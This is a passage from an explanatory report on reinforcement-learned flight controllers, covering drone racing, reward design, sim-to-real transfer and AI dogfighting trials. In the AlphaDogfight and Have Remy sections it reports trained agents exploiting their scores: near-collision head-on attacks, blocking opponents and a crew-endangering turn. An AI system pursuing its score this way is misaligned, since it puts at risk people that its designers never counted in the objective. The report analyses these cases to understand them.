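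MonoRace reached 28 m/s, or just over 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival system with a separate planning module. That system reached 43 km/h in the championship's individual time trial and still earned podium places in several events.

### From the camera to the motors

MonoRace has one forward-facing camera, which takes 90 images a second. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to gates, and ordinary software finds the gates' corners and compares them with a map of the track to calculate the drone's position. This calculation needs the approximate position of every gate, although Live Science reports that the drone flew without a preloaded map.

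Between camera images, the state estimator relies on an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures turning speed. A Kalman filter predicts the drone's motion from these sensors and corrects the prediction whenever the camera provides a new position. The size of each correction depends on how uncertain the filter's estimate is.

A second network, the controller, receives only the result:

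- position relative to the next gate (3 numbers)
- velocity (3)
- orientation (3)
- turning speeds (3)
- motor speeds (4)
- position and direction of the gate after next (4)

These add up to 20 inputs, though Bahnam and colleagues give the total as 24. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same lab, gives 20 for the same list. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, one for each motor. It therefore has 9,924 weights and biases if there are 20 inputs, or 10,180 if there are 24.

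The network can raise a motor's command from zero to full power in one update, or 2 milliseconds, but the motor itself takes about 25 milliseconds to complete 63% of a change in speed.

Training used PPO in a simulator without images. De Croon told Live Science that it was a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator that ran really fast". At every step, the simulator gave the network the drone's exact position, speed and orientation. On the real drone, those numbers are estimates, and the network gets no information about how uncertain they are.

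### What the score rewarded

The score for each simulated step of 10 milliseconds had up to eight parts.

| Part of the score | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Reward for progress | Distance gained towards the centre of the next gate, up to a cap |
| Reward for passing a gate | A fixed bonus |
| Penalty for turning | The square of the turning speed |
| Penalty for passing off-centre | Distance from the gate's centre |
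| Penalty for looking away | Angle between the camera's direction and the next gate, if above 60° |
| Penalty for motor changes | Change in each motor's command beyond a threshold |
| Penalty for low power | How far each motor's command is below 0.5 |
| Penalty for crashing | 10 points |

Nothing in this list measures lap time, which decides races. Networks learn more easily from a score based on progress, but it leads them to a different path from the fastest one. Ferede and colleagues calculated that the fastest possible lap of a small figure-of-eight track takes 1.07 seconds and passes close to the edges of the gates. The fastest lap through the centres takes 1.53 seconds. Their best networks took 1.6 seconds in simulation, so most of the time they lost came from aiming for the centres, as the score encouraged. On a real track, aiming for the centres also leaves room for errors.

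The Delft team added the two penalties on motor commands later, after an early network had switched its motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power and overheated them. The Boston University group had met the same fault with Neuroflight. The Delft team first penalised low power, and one of the six networks it used at the competition was trained with that penalty. Penalising large changes in the commands worked better, and the team used this penalty to train its two fastest networks. Even then, the second fastest could change a motor's command by 30% of its range in a single simulated step without being penalised.

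### Why the designers had to reward looking at the gates

In the simulator, the network received the drone's exact position wherever the camera pointed, so turning away from the gates did not make that position less accurate. On the real drone, the camera has to see a gate to correct the estimated position. The designers therefore hand-wrote a penalty for looking away.

In most of the networks, the penalty for facing away from the next gate was mild. M18, for example, lost about 0.012 points per step for facing 70° away from the gate and gained 0.2 for flying towards it at 20 m/s, so the drone could still face away briefly if that saved time. The two fastest networks were trained with penalty weights five and ten times as large.

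Swift's designers also trained it without images and rewarded it for keeping the next gate in view. The human pilots still turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some manoeuvres using its motion sensors and features of the hall other than the next gate.

Networks that receive images during training can learn to look at gates without a reward for doing so. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a network that flew from camera pixels. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a later system from the Delft lab, which receives outlines of the gates and sets the motors directly. In both cases, a network that turned away from the gates lost information it needed to earn its score. This isn't a general rule for image-based networks, since Verraest and colleagues list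 two earlier ones that kept the reward.

SkyDreamer still learned to switch its motors between full power and none, and its designers added a smoothness penalty based on the Boston group's work. In their simulator, looking away hurt the drone's performance, but the motors could not overheat. Designers have to write a penalty by hand for whatever the simulator leaves out, and they often discover what is missing when the real drone fails.

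### When the accelerometer saturated

MonoRace's accelerometer can measure up to 16 g. The networks learned manoeuvres with up to 7 g of thrust, and frame vibration and sensor noise pushed the readings past the limit. This happened mainly in the split-S, where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through the one beneath it, and in a fast turn early in the second lap. Above its limit, the sensor often gave inconsistent readings instead of a steady 16 g, which made the problem harder to detect.

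The state estimator adds up acceleration to get velocity, and velocity to get position. If the acceleration reading is wrong by 5 g for a fifth of a second, the estimated velocity ends up wrong by about 10 m/s and the position by about 1 m, which is more than the distance from the centre of a gate to its edge. The position error then grows by about another metre every tenth of a second until something corrects the velocity estimate.

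The camera should correct errors in the drone's estimated position. However, the software uses that estimate to choose which part of the image to examine, and it rejects camera results that differ too much from the estimate, so a large error can prevent its own correction. In several flights the estimate diverged and the drone crashed, although the network's commands would have suited the position it was given.

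This happened because the simulator had no accelerometer and no part of the score depended on acceleration. The simulator ended a flight if the drone turned faster than 1,700 degrees per second, but it set no limit on acceleration. If it had included a 16 g accelerometer and an estimator that relied on it, the same manoeuvres would have led to simulated crashes and lower scores.

Ferede and colleagues had already seen propeller vibration push an accelerometer past 16 g in their own flight hall, and had solved the problem by mounting the flight board on soft gel pads. The problem returned in Abu Dhabi on the organisers' drones, whose sensors varied in quality.

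#### The repair

The team left the network unchanged and fixed the estimator. The new version uses the training simulator's equations to calculate the acceleration the drone should have, given its motor speeds and velocity. It smooths the calculated and measured values in the same way and compares them. If they differ by more than 22 m/s² (about 2.2 g), the estimator uses the calculated acceleration instead of the measured one. It also treats its own estimate as less certain, which gives the camera's results more weight.

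M17, the network that won the time trial, completed five of its seven flights, and the saturated sensor caused both crashes. It completed two of four flights with the original estimator and all three with the repaired one. Seven flights are too few to prove much. If the repair had made no difference, there would still have been a 29% chance of both crashes falling among the four earlier flights.

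The log of a flight in which the drone hit the lower gate of the split-S provides better evidence. Bahnam and colleagues ran both versions of the estimator on it. The repaired version's estimate followed the drone's path into the gate, and it predicted where gates would appear in the camera images much more accurately than the original did.

Another possible repair was to penalize acceleration, which would probably have kept the sensor within its range but slowed the drone. Verraest and colleagues removed the accelerometer from SkyDreamer's inputs because it had caused problems for MonoRace, and SkyDreamer still flew at up to 6 g.

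During hard acceleration, high thrust also bent the camera's long cables, which sometimes touched other electronics. The resulting interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely, and in the other, the drone covered more than 25 m without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Another flight finished both laps with half its images corrupted, because the software ignored the damaged parts and relied on the motion sensors in between. The team later fixed the hardware.

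### Varying the simulated drone

The Delft lab relied on domain randomisation to transfer its networks from the simulator to real drones. Ferede and colleagues measured its effect by training networks for a racing drone with 5-inch propellers, varying each of the simulated drone's physical properties by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30%. They flew each network on the real drone three times for 12 seconds, then repeated each flight in a simulator set to the drone's measured properties.

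| Variation in training | Simulated flights that crashed | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 59 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 58 | 46 |
| 20% | 0.3% | 58 | 48 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 48 | 42 |

The network trained without variation was the fastest in simulation but failed on the real drone, even though its simulated crash rate was only 2%. Gräfe and colleagues had managed to make a drone hover with a network trained without variation, but small errors in the model matter more at racing speeds. The network trained with 30% variation was less likely to crash in simulation but slower both there and on the real drone.

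With a wider range, one network could fly two drones, one with 5-inch propellers and the other with 3-inch propellers and about half the thrust-to-weight ratio. The network had no memory and no input identifying the drone. Ferede and colleagues tried adding recent commands, earlier readings or the drone's physical properties as inputs, and found no clear improvement.

The team used even wider ranges for MonoRace, with the widest for the slower, safer networks. The number in the name of each of the six competition networks is its fastest time in whole seconds.

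| Network | Thrust factor | Top motor speed | Motor response time | Simulated gate opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | ±15% | ±15% | ±30% | 0.55 m |
| M17 | ±40% | ±33% | ±50% | 0.45 m |
| M18 | ±40% | ±30% | ±40% | 0.50 m |
| M19 | ±50% | ±30% | ±50% | 0.45 m |
| M22 | ±50% | ±30% | ±50% | 0.40 m |
| M23 | ±50% | ±40% | ±55% | 0.40 m |

Full thrust is proportional to the thrust factor and to the square of the top motor speed, so the two ranges compound. Full thrust in M23's simulated drones ranged from about 0.2 to 2.9 times normal, and the weakest drones could barely hover. For M16, the range was about 0.6 to 1.5 times normal.

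The simulated gates provided a second safety margin. The real openings were 1.5 m wide, but M23 trained with openings of 0.4 m. The simulator treated the drone as a point, so the narrower openings left room for its width and for errors in its estimated position. M22 and M23 also received no extra reward for making progress faster than 10 m/s.

On M16's fastest lap, the measured forces, turning accelerations and motor speeds were mostly within 30% of the model's predictions. They sometimes differed by more, but the drone stayed under control. M16 had trained with less than 30% variation in some properties, including thrust, so the lap suggests that the network could handle somewhat more variation than it had trained with, though one lap can't show how much more.

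### Speed, reliability and what the simulator predicted

To see how well the simulator predicted performance, Bahnam and colleagues flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every physical property by up to 30%. The average simulated times were close to the real ones, so it is unlikely that the networks gained much speed from a fault in the simulator. However, the simulator did use Euler's method, which had given Sims's swimmers free energy.

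The simulator predicted crashes less well. All six networks completed roughly 90% of their simulated flights, and M16, the fastest, completed 94%. On the real drone, M17 completed 71%. Both of its crashes involved a sensor that the simulator did not include, so more simulated flights would not have revealed the problem.

M23 was the most reliable in the air, completing 38 of 43 flights, or 88%. Bahnam and colleagues report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across the six networks. The ranges and margins used in training make this plausible, but the published success rates are weaker evidence for it. With so few flights, M17's true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%, and M23's from about 76% to 95%. M17's record also includes four flights with the faulty estimator.

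The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle often changed after a crash or repair. To correct for this, the team flew the track with one of the slower, safer networks, and software adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gates lined up with the ones in the images. The drone was then ready for a faster network. People chose how much risk to take by choosing which network to load, and a network could not fly more cautiously once the drone was clearly ahead. Kaufmann and colleagues noticed the same limitation in Swift, which always flew for the fastest expected time, while human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

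### How dependable was it?

Even M23 was unreliable by the standards of most machines. It failed five times in 43 flights of about 24 seconds each, or once every three or four minutes in the air. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or to work still in progress, which makes the network less to blame, but anyone using the drone would still have had a crash. Racing also tolerates more risk than other uses of drones, and at least four of the human pilots' runs in the tournament have no finishing time either.

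The case for dependability rests more on what caused the failures. The team traced the main ones to physical causes, such as hot motors, a saturated sensor and a bent cable, and corrected each with a penalty, a change to the estimator or a hardware repair. After the team repaired the estimator, the network could fly the manoeuvres that had caused the crashes, with its weights unchanged. Bahnam and colleagues describe no fault that required working out what individual weights were doing.

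However, the team found these faults by flying. The lab had seen the accelerometer saturate before, yet the problem still caused crashes in Abu Dhabi. Optimizing for speed pushes every part of a drone harder, including parts the simulator leaves out, so faster networks are likely to expose new weaknesses. A conventional controller flying the same 7 g turns could have overloaded the same sensor. But an engineer who plans a path for such a controller usually decides how hard the drone will turn, whereas MonoRace's designers learned this from the trained network.

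### The collision in the four-drone race

MonoRace also raced against three other autonomous drones. It took off first and flew much faster than some of the others, so it had to overtake them on its second lap. It flew into another team's drone and finished third.

This was predictable from the network's inputs, because none of the 20 numbers described another drone. The network had also trained alone on an empty track. More training with the same inputs could not have taught it to avoid a drone it could not detect. Bahnam and colleagues expected the main difficulty to be adding detection without making the system too complex or too slow.

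In the championship's next season, in January 2026, the Delft lab won the main multi-drone race, which required drones to avoid each other in flight, according to DroneLife. It came second in the speed contest, finishing in 12.832 seconds against 12.032 for Abu Dhabi's TII Racing, Bernama reported. TII Racing's drone then met the human champion MinChan Kim in a best-of-nine match. Kim won the deciding race after the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

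## Controllers trained against opponents: simulated dogfights and drone races

MonoRace's network trained alone on an empty track, and when it raced other drones, it flew into one. Some designers instead train a controller against an opponent, often a copy of itself. Such controllers have developed tactics that nobody specified, including head-on gun attacks by simulated fighter jets and blocking by racing drones.

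An opponent produces this effect because it keeps changing which behaviour scores well, even though the scoring rule stays the same. Suppose two simulated fighters each earn points for getting behind the other. At first, speeding towards the other's tail works. Then one learns to brake hard when chased, so that its pursuer overshoots and ends up in front. Pursuers now do better by keeping their distance. The designers specified neither braking nor keeping a distance; each behaviour arose in response to an improvement by the other side.

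### Breeding manoeuvres for the X-31

*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes an early project that used a genetic algorithm to look for surprising tactics for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could keep manoeuvring after its wings had stalled. Conventional fighters avoid stalling, so established tactics made little use of this ability.

The system evolved rules that each paired a condition with an action. One rule might be "if the opponent is close behind and faster, pitch up hard and roll left". A computer used the rules to fly simulated one-on-one fights, scored the outcomes and made new rules from the successful ones. People could read the resulting rules, as they could later read the DelFly's behaviour tree.

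The researchers wanted new ideas for tactics, not a program to fly the aircraft. An odd result is much less dangerous in that case, because a person considers each manoeuvre before anyone tries it in the air. Test pilots assessed the manoeuvres and approved of them, but objected that the opposing aircraft always followed the same strategy. A manoeuvre evolved against one fixed opponent may exploit that opponent's habits and fail against any other.

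Smith and colleagues then let both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but it became hard to tell how good these were. The researchers blamed the "red queen effect", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If both sides improve equally, each still wins half its fights, as if neither had improved. The two sides can also repeatedly rediscover old tactics once the opponent can no longer counter them.

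### How the AlphaDogfight agents trained

Twenty years later, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest for programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran it. Eight teams entered programs, called agents. Each agent received the positions, speeds and orientations of both aircraft and returned settings for the throttle and flight controls.

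APL also trained agents for the teams to practise against, using a method that addressed part of the red queen problem. Each new agent fought frozen copies of earlier agents, meeting the better ones more often, and once it won often enough, the software froze a copy of it too. Each agent had an Elo rating, as chess players do, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Beating earlier agents shows measurable progress, at least against them, but a single rating can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

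A fight produces a result only at the end, so the training algorithm gets little feedback to improve on. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with their all-or-nothing reward for quadrotors. Designers can add points for intermediate steps, such as pointing the nose near the opponent, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour. APL preferred to start its agents on easier fights and raise the difficulty in stages.

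The aerospace company Lockheed Martin did add such points. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes its agent, which had three networks trained with different rewards and a fourth that chose which of them should fly. The agent finished second. The winner came from Heron Systems, a small company whose vice president of research told Host, in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, that it used reinforcement learning for everything from handling the aircraft to choosing tactics.

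Heron trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 others, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The league's members had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. This variety protects against the weakness that the test pilots noticed in the X-31 work, because an agent gets little reward for a trick that beats only one of its many opponents.

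Accounts of how much Falco practised differ widely. Aviation Week mentions both "at least 4 billion training examples" and billions of dogfights, while the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, wrote that the competing agents practised in thousands of simulations. Aviation Week also compares Falco's training to 30 years of flying. Falco issued about ten commands a second, so 4 billion decisions would take about 13 years of simulated flight, whereas 4 billion one-minute dogfights would take about 7,600 years. The first figure is much closer to 30 years, so the 4 billion examples were probably decisions or short pieces of flight.

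### The human pilot loses 5–0

At the finals in August 2020, Falco shot down other agents 213 times and lost 16 times, the Center for Public Integrity reported. It beat Lockheed's agent 16 to 4. It then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and flew the simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights, and Banger never managed to fire at it.

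Falco turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft rushed at each other, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes passing within 100 feet of the other aircraft. Human pilots rarely attack this way. In its account of the contest, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had expected its own agent to win by getting behind its opponents, called Falco's tactic difficult to execute.

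US training rules also forbid it. Pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, and may not fire at an angle of more than 135°, where 0° is from directly behind and 180° is head-on. The distance prevents pilots from colliding or flying through the wreckage of an aircraft they have just destroyed. Col. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator. Banger still felt held back by them. He said his training made him uncomfortable with positions where he might hit something, and that the AI exploited this.

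### Why flying head-on scored well

The rules of the simulator explain most of the tactic. No agent fired a gun. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone extending from its own nose, and Pope and colleagues give the rate of damage per second as

(3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. The formula applied between 500 and 3,000 feet, and outside this range the damage was zero.

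| Distance | Damage per second | Largest aiming error that still hits |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 0 | 52 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 35 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 17 ft |
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 9 ft |

Two aircraft flying at each other, each at 500 mph, close the gap by about 1,470 feet per second, so they cross the damaging range in 1.7 seconds. The total damage is 1,250 divided by the closing speed, or 0.85. If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, one perfectly aimed approach nearly destroys it. Getting behind a skilled opponent takes far longer and does no damage until it succeeds.

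Both aircraft can score on such an approach, so the one that aims more steadily wins. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that Falco won many of its fights against Lockheed's agent because, when both had their noses on target, Lockheed's aircraft drifted out of line for fractions of a second. He credited Falco's smooth control. Lockheed's agent issued 50 commands a second, five times as many as Falco. Jerky commands, which overheat a quadrotor's motors, would have swung the cone off its target here.

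This precision depended on the simulator giving each agent the exact position and motion of its opponent, without sensor noise. At a range of 1,000 feet, a 20-foot error in the opponent's position would make even a perfectly steady aircraft miss. Banger's display supplied much of the same information, but he had to read it and move a joystick.

The near misses follow from the same rules. Damage per second is highest just before 500 feet, so a controller earns more points if it keeps aiming until then. At a closing speed of 1,470 feet per second, an aircraft on a collision course then has a third of a second before impact. A 9 g turn, about the hardest an F-16 can make, moves it only 17 feet sideways in that time. Passing within 100 feet was therefore a by-product of aiming for as long as it earned points, since going closer than 500 feet earned none in itself.

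A near miss also lost no points. Pope and colleagues name two ways for an aircraft to lose health, the opponent's gun and flying below 1,000 feet, and do not mention collisions or debris. Dropping below the altitude limit lost the fight, and Heron's agents had once done so in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron concentrated on fixing this before the finals, and in the last fight Falco stayed above the limit when Banger tried to draw it down. Heron could train its agent to avoid a danger that the simulator penalized, but the danger of a collision did not affect the result.

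The Center for Public Integrity attributed the tactic to the AI's lack of a self-preservation instinct. But Falco did avoid being shot down, and it eventually avoided hitting the altitude limit, since both ended the fight. A simpler explanation is that its training covered only the dangers that affected its score.

### Was it a fault?

Javorsek suggested that the agents might have been exploiting an error in the simulator, "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). Feldt's brake programs had exploited a simulator error. But the published rules are enough to explain Falco's attacks without one, and Lockheed's agent, trained separately and with different methods, also ended up nose to nose with its opponents.

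It is less clear whether the behaviour was unwanted. The 500-foot rule exists for training and would not apply in a real fight, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at an enemy. A high risk of collision might be acceptable for an aircraft with nobody on board, but its owner would presumably want to decide how much risk to accept, and the simulator did not penalise that risk at all.

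A more accurate simulator, with noisy sensors and deadly collisions, would have reduced the tactic's advantage, but the tactic might still have been the best one available. Nobody can tell from the contest, because the noise, the collisions and the physical strain on the pilot were all missing at once. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek as claiming only that the AI consistently beat a human "in this limited environment".

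The 5–0 score is also less informative than five independent wins would be, because Banger was learning as he went while Falco's weights were frozen. He lasted longest in the fifth fight, after he gave up standard tactics and turned sharply out of the plane of the fight. In five more fights, he might have kept losing, or he might have found a weakness that none of the 102 agents in the league had exposed.

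### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put such agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The US military had long prohibited machine learning in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) reports that AI algorithms flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16, the first such test in the air.

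Strauss (2024) reports in *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* that the fights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft flew at each other at 1,200 mph. Head-on attacks had suited Falco, but now they put the lives of the people on board at risk. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch that could disconnect the agent and did not depend on its software. They never had to use it during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place.

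A switch of this kind limits the harm that unintended behaviour can do, but doesn't change the behaviour. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 mph cover the last 500 feet between them in 0.28 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react, so the pilots must have had to judge much earlier whether an approach was going wrong. Designers can also add a distance rule, either as a penalty in the agent's score or in separate software that overrides the agent. The official announcements describe the switch more fully than either of these methods.

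#### 100,000 changed lines

Strauss writes that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights during the programme. Strauss gives no reason for the changes, so the figure doesn't show how much bad flying the team corrected. The changed lines could belong to the agents, the software connecting them to the aircraft, safety limits or new test scenarios. Retraining a network can also add thousands of lines without anyone editing a rule, if engineers store its weights as a table in the program, as Hegre and colleagues did for their quadrotor.

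The figure is better evidence of how quickly the team could revise software that lives depended on. Whether that speed is reassuring depends on how thoroughly the team checked each version. Frequent revisions let a team correct a fault soon after a flight exposes it, but each revision is also a controller that has not flown before.

The Secretary of the Air Force rode in the AI-controlled F-16 on a later flight, on 2 May 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, supplied algorithms for the programme. Its founder told FlightGlobal that the algorithms had developed tactics no human pilot would be likely to use (*'It will improvise': Shield AI's dogfighting algorithm developed novel fighter tactics*). This is consistent with what happened in the simulator, but the claim comes from the company that sells the algorithms.

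### A left turn that lifted the crew out of their seats

A more detailed account of odd flying comes from a project called Have Remy, in which students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. Defense One (2026) explains that the project is named after the rat in *Ratatouille* who steers a cook by the hair. The aircraft was again the X-62A, and the missiles were simulated even when it was in the air.

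Lockheed developed dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomised conditions, according to Aerospace America. The best moved up to more accurate simulators, and at least five flew the real aircraft over about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft until it dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew took over again.

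The agents mostly rolled and pulled, or wove from side to side, as the pilots expected. On one flight, the agent needed to turn left. A pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed forward. This also turns the aircraft left, but it presses the crew up against their straps instead of down into their seats. 1st Lt. James Wang, in the front seat, remembered floating out of his seat as the turn became a dive.

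People tolerate much less force in this direction, so pilots avoid such turns. Both turns would earn the same score if it counted only whether the missile misses, unless the simulator includes a pilot who can be hurt or an aircraft that is weaker in one direction. The manoeuvre might be sensible on an uncrewed aircraft. This is probably the same kind of gap as the missing collisions in AlphaDogfight, but that can't be confirmed without the training score.

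Lockheed's engineers used the crew's reports to correct the code and had it back on the aircraft within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Three participants told Aerospace America that the agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight, though they were judging their own project. They did not measure success by missiles dodged, since in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have worked.

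Because the missiles were simulated, a computer still had their exact positions. Another series of flights removed some of this advantage. Flightline Weekly reports that Lockheed's agents reacted to readings from a real infrared sensor, which detects other aircraft by their heat. The company called the result effective and reliable. For a tactic like Falco's, it would be useful to know how far the aim drifts with such a sensor, but that information is likely to stay classified.

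### Racing drones trained against each other

Small drones allow more open experiments. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two networks in simulation by racing them against each other, then flew them on 32-gram Crazyflie quadrotors. Each network commanded thrust and body rates. Its 42 inputs included the opponent's position and velocity, which MonoRace's network did not receive.

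Swift and MonoRace had earned points for getting closer to the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues removed this progress reward and scored events instead:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while in the lead | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while in the lead | 50 |
| Touching something | −0.1 |
| Crashing out of the race | −2 |

The reward also included a small penalty for commanding fast turns. The paper describes the overall scheme as a reward for winning, which is nearly right. On a lap with six gates, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points and one that follows it earns 30. The 30 points matter because a controller early in training can learn from them to fly through gates before it can win.

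The table has no entry for speed, overtaking or blocking. But passing a gate first is worth 5 extra points and finishing the lap first is worth 50, so a drone gains from anything that keeps it ahead. It can stay ahead by flying faster or by taking a slower line that leaves the opponent no room. Under a progress reward, the slower line would only lose time.

#### What a progress reward discourages

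The researchers compared four networks, two trained alone and two trained against opponents. In each pair, one network got the progress reward and the other got the event reward. The progress-reward network trained against opponents also got extra points for overtaking. The researchers put obstacles on the tracks so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. The table gives the share of simulated three-lap runs that the two solo-trained networks completed.

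| Track | Progress reward | Event reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex track | 98% | 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The progress reward worked better on open tracks, giving laps 10 to 12% shorter, but it failed completely with obstacles. The drone loses a point for every metre it moves away from the gate and earns the points back when it returns, so a successful detour loses almost nothing overall. Early in training, however, a network that tries a detour loses points at once and usually crashes before it earns any back, so the algorithm learns to avoid detours.

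Only the network trained through competition could handle the complex track with obstacles. In simulated races across all the tracks, it won 91% of the time on average. Against the network trained alone with the progress reward, it won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Adding points for overtaking to the progress reward did not help, and often led to more defeats than training alone.

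#### Blocking and caution

In one real race, the leading drone was only slightly ahead and flew a wide curve into a gate, forcing its pursuer to the outside, where it hit the frame. When the opponent had already crashed, the same network took a safer path. Pasumarti and colleagues call the wide curve a learned blocking manoeuvre. They do not report how often it occurred, and a single wide turn could have other causes. But the score would be expected to produce blocking, because it did not penalise a drone when its opponent crashed.

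The network also flew more slowly once its opponent had crashed. On the complex track in simulation, it averaged 5.9 m/s against an active opponent and 5.3 m/s after the opponent had crashed. At the final gate, its speed was 8.3 m/s in the first case and 5.4 m/s in the second. With the opponent out, the network's lead was safe, and it could lose points only by crashing. It could distinguish the two situations because its inputs included the opponent's position and speed. Swift and MonoRace couldn't adjust their speed in this way.

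#### Better transfer, on few flights

Pasumarti and colleagues' most unexpected result was that the competitive network had a smaller reality gap than the network trained alone on the progress reward, although both used the same simulator, domain randomisation and drones. On the figure of eight, average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.43 m/s for the competitive network and 0.76 m/s for the solo-trained one. The competitive network also crashed less often, and was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles in real flight.

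The researchers suspect that an opponent works like more domain randomisation. A rival gets in the way, forces late corrections and pushes the drone into situations it would never meet alone, so the network practises recovering from a wider range of situations. They leave this explanation for others to test.

Each comparison rests on only three races of three laps, so the results call for caution. The two networks differed both in their reward and in whether they had trained with an opponent, so the real flights can't show which of these helped. The networks also raced each other, so the solo-trained one had to share the track with another drone for the first time. Some of its trouble may have come from the other drone rather than from the real air and motors.

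Training against one opponent did not prepare the competitive network for all others. On the real complex track, it beat the solo-trained progress network twice, and the third race ended in a draw after a collision. On the figure of eight, it drew all three races against the network trained with the overtaking reward. That network had transferred badly to the real drone, flew erratically and lost to every other opponent. The competitive network had only raced a competent opponent before. It crashed once while racing to the first gate and twice more when it was already clearly ahead.

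## Programmed controllers: their own surprises, and what can be checked in each kind

The racing network that had only raced competent opponents crashed when it raced an erratic one. Any controller can fail outside the conditions it was built for, and in operation a trained network can fairly be described as a smarter PLC. But people find and repair faults in the two differently, because a person wrote the PLC's rules and usually knows what each one is for.

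### How far the comparison holds

Both kinds of controller compute outputs from inputs by a procedure that stays fixed during operation, and neither has an aim beyond its task. A programmed controller closes a valve because a condition in its program is true, and a neural controller speeds up a motor because a sum of products came out higher. A PLC could run a small flight network, which needs only a few thousand multiplications, but many PLCs would be too slow to fly a drone this way.

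Some networks are also close relatives of the PID controller. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a height controller with a single ReLU unit, where e is the height error in metres:

extra throttle = 0.2e + 0.3 × ReLU(e − 1)

Up to an error of 1 m, the second term is zero and each metre adds 0.2. Beyond 1 m, each metre adds 0.5. The formula is therefore two proportional controllers joined at e = 1. A larger ReLU network joins many more, each with its own gains for one region of inputs. *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to expect such networks to suit flight control.

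The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Hand-written program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the mapping | A person wrote each rule | A search set the weights, using a score and simulator that people wrote |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, one rule at a time | Every number is visible, but few mean anything alone |
| Outside tested conditions | The rules apply as written, suitable or not | The output is a side effect of weights tuned for other conditions |
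| Usual repair | Edit the rule and test again | Retrain, or change the software around the network |

The second row makes the programs look better than they are. ArduPilot had about 678,000 lines of code and over 50,000 recorded changes by 2022, according to *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022). Nobody can keep all of that code in mind, whereas MonoRace's whole network fits in about 10,000 numbers. But a programmer who suspects the landing logic can find and read the lines that deal with landing, and a network has no equivalent section to read.

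Repairs differ for the same reason. The Delft researchers repaired the DelFly's behaviour tree by changing a few numbers. Retraining a network, however, can have side effects anywhere, so its designers have to retest the whole network. Editing one rule in a large program can also have side effects, but a programmer can at least trace which other parts use that rule.

### A hand-written rule that builds up trouble

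A program can be short, readable and correct in every line and still surprise its author. The classic example in control engineering is integrator windup, which comes from the integral term of a PID controller.

Take the height rule from the start and add an integral term to deal with weak batteries:

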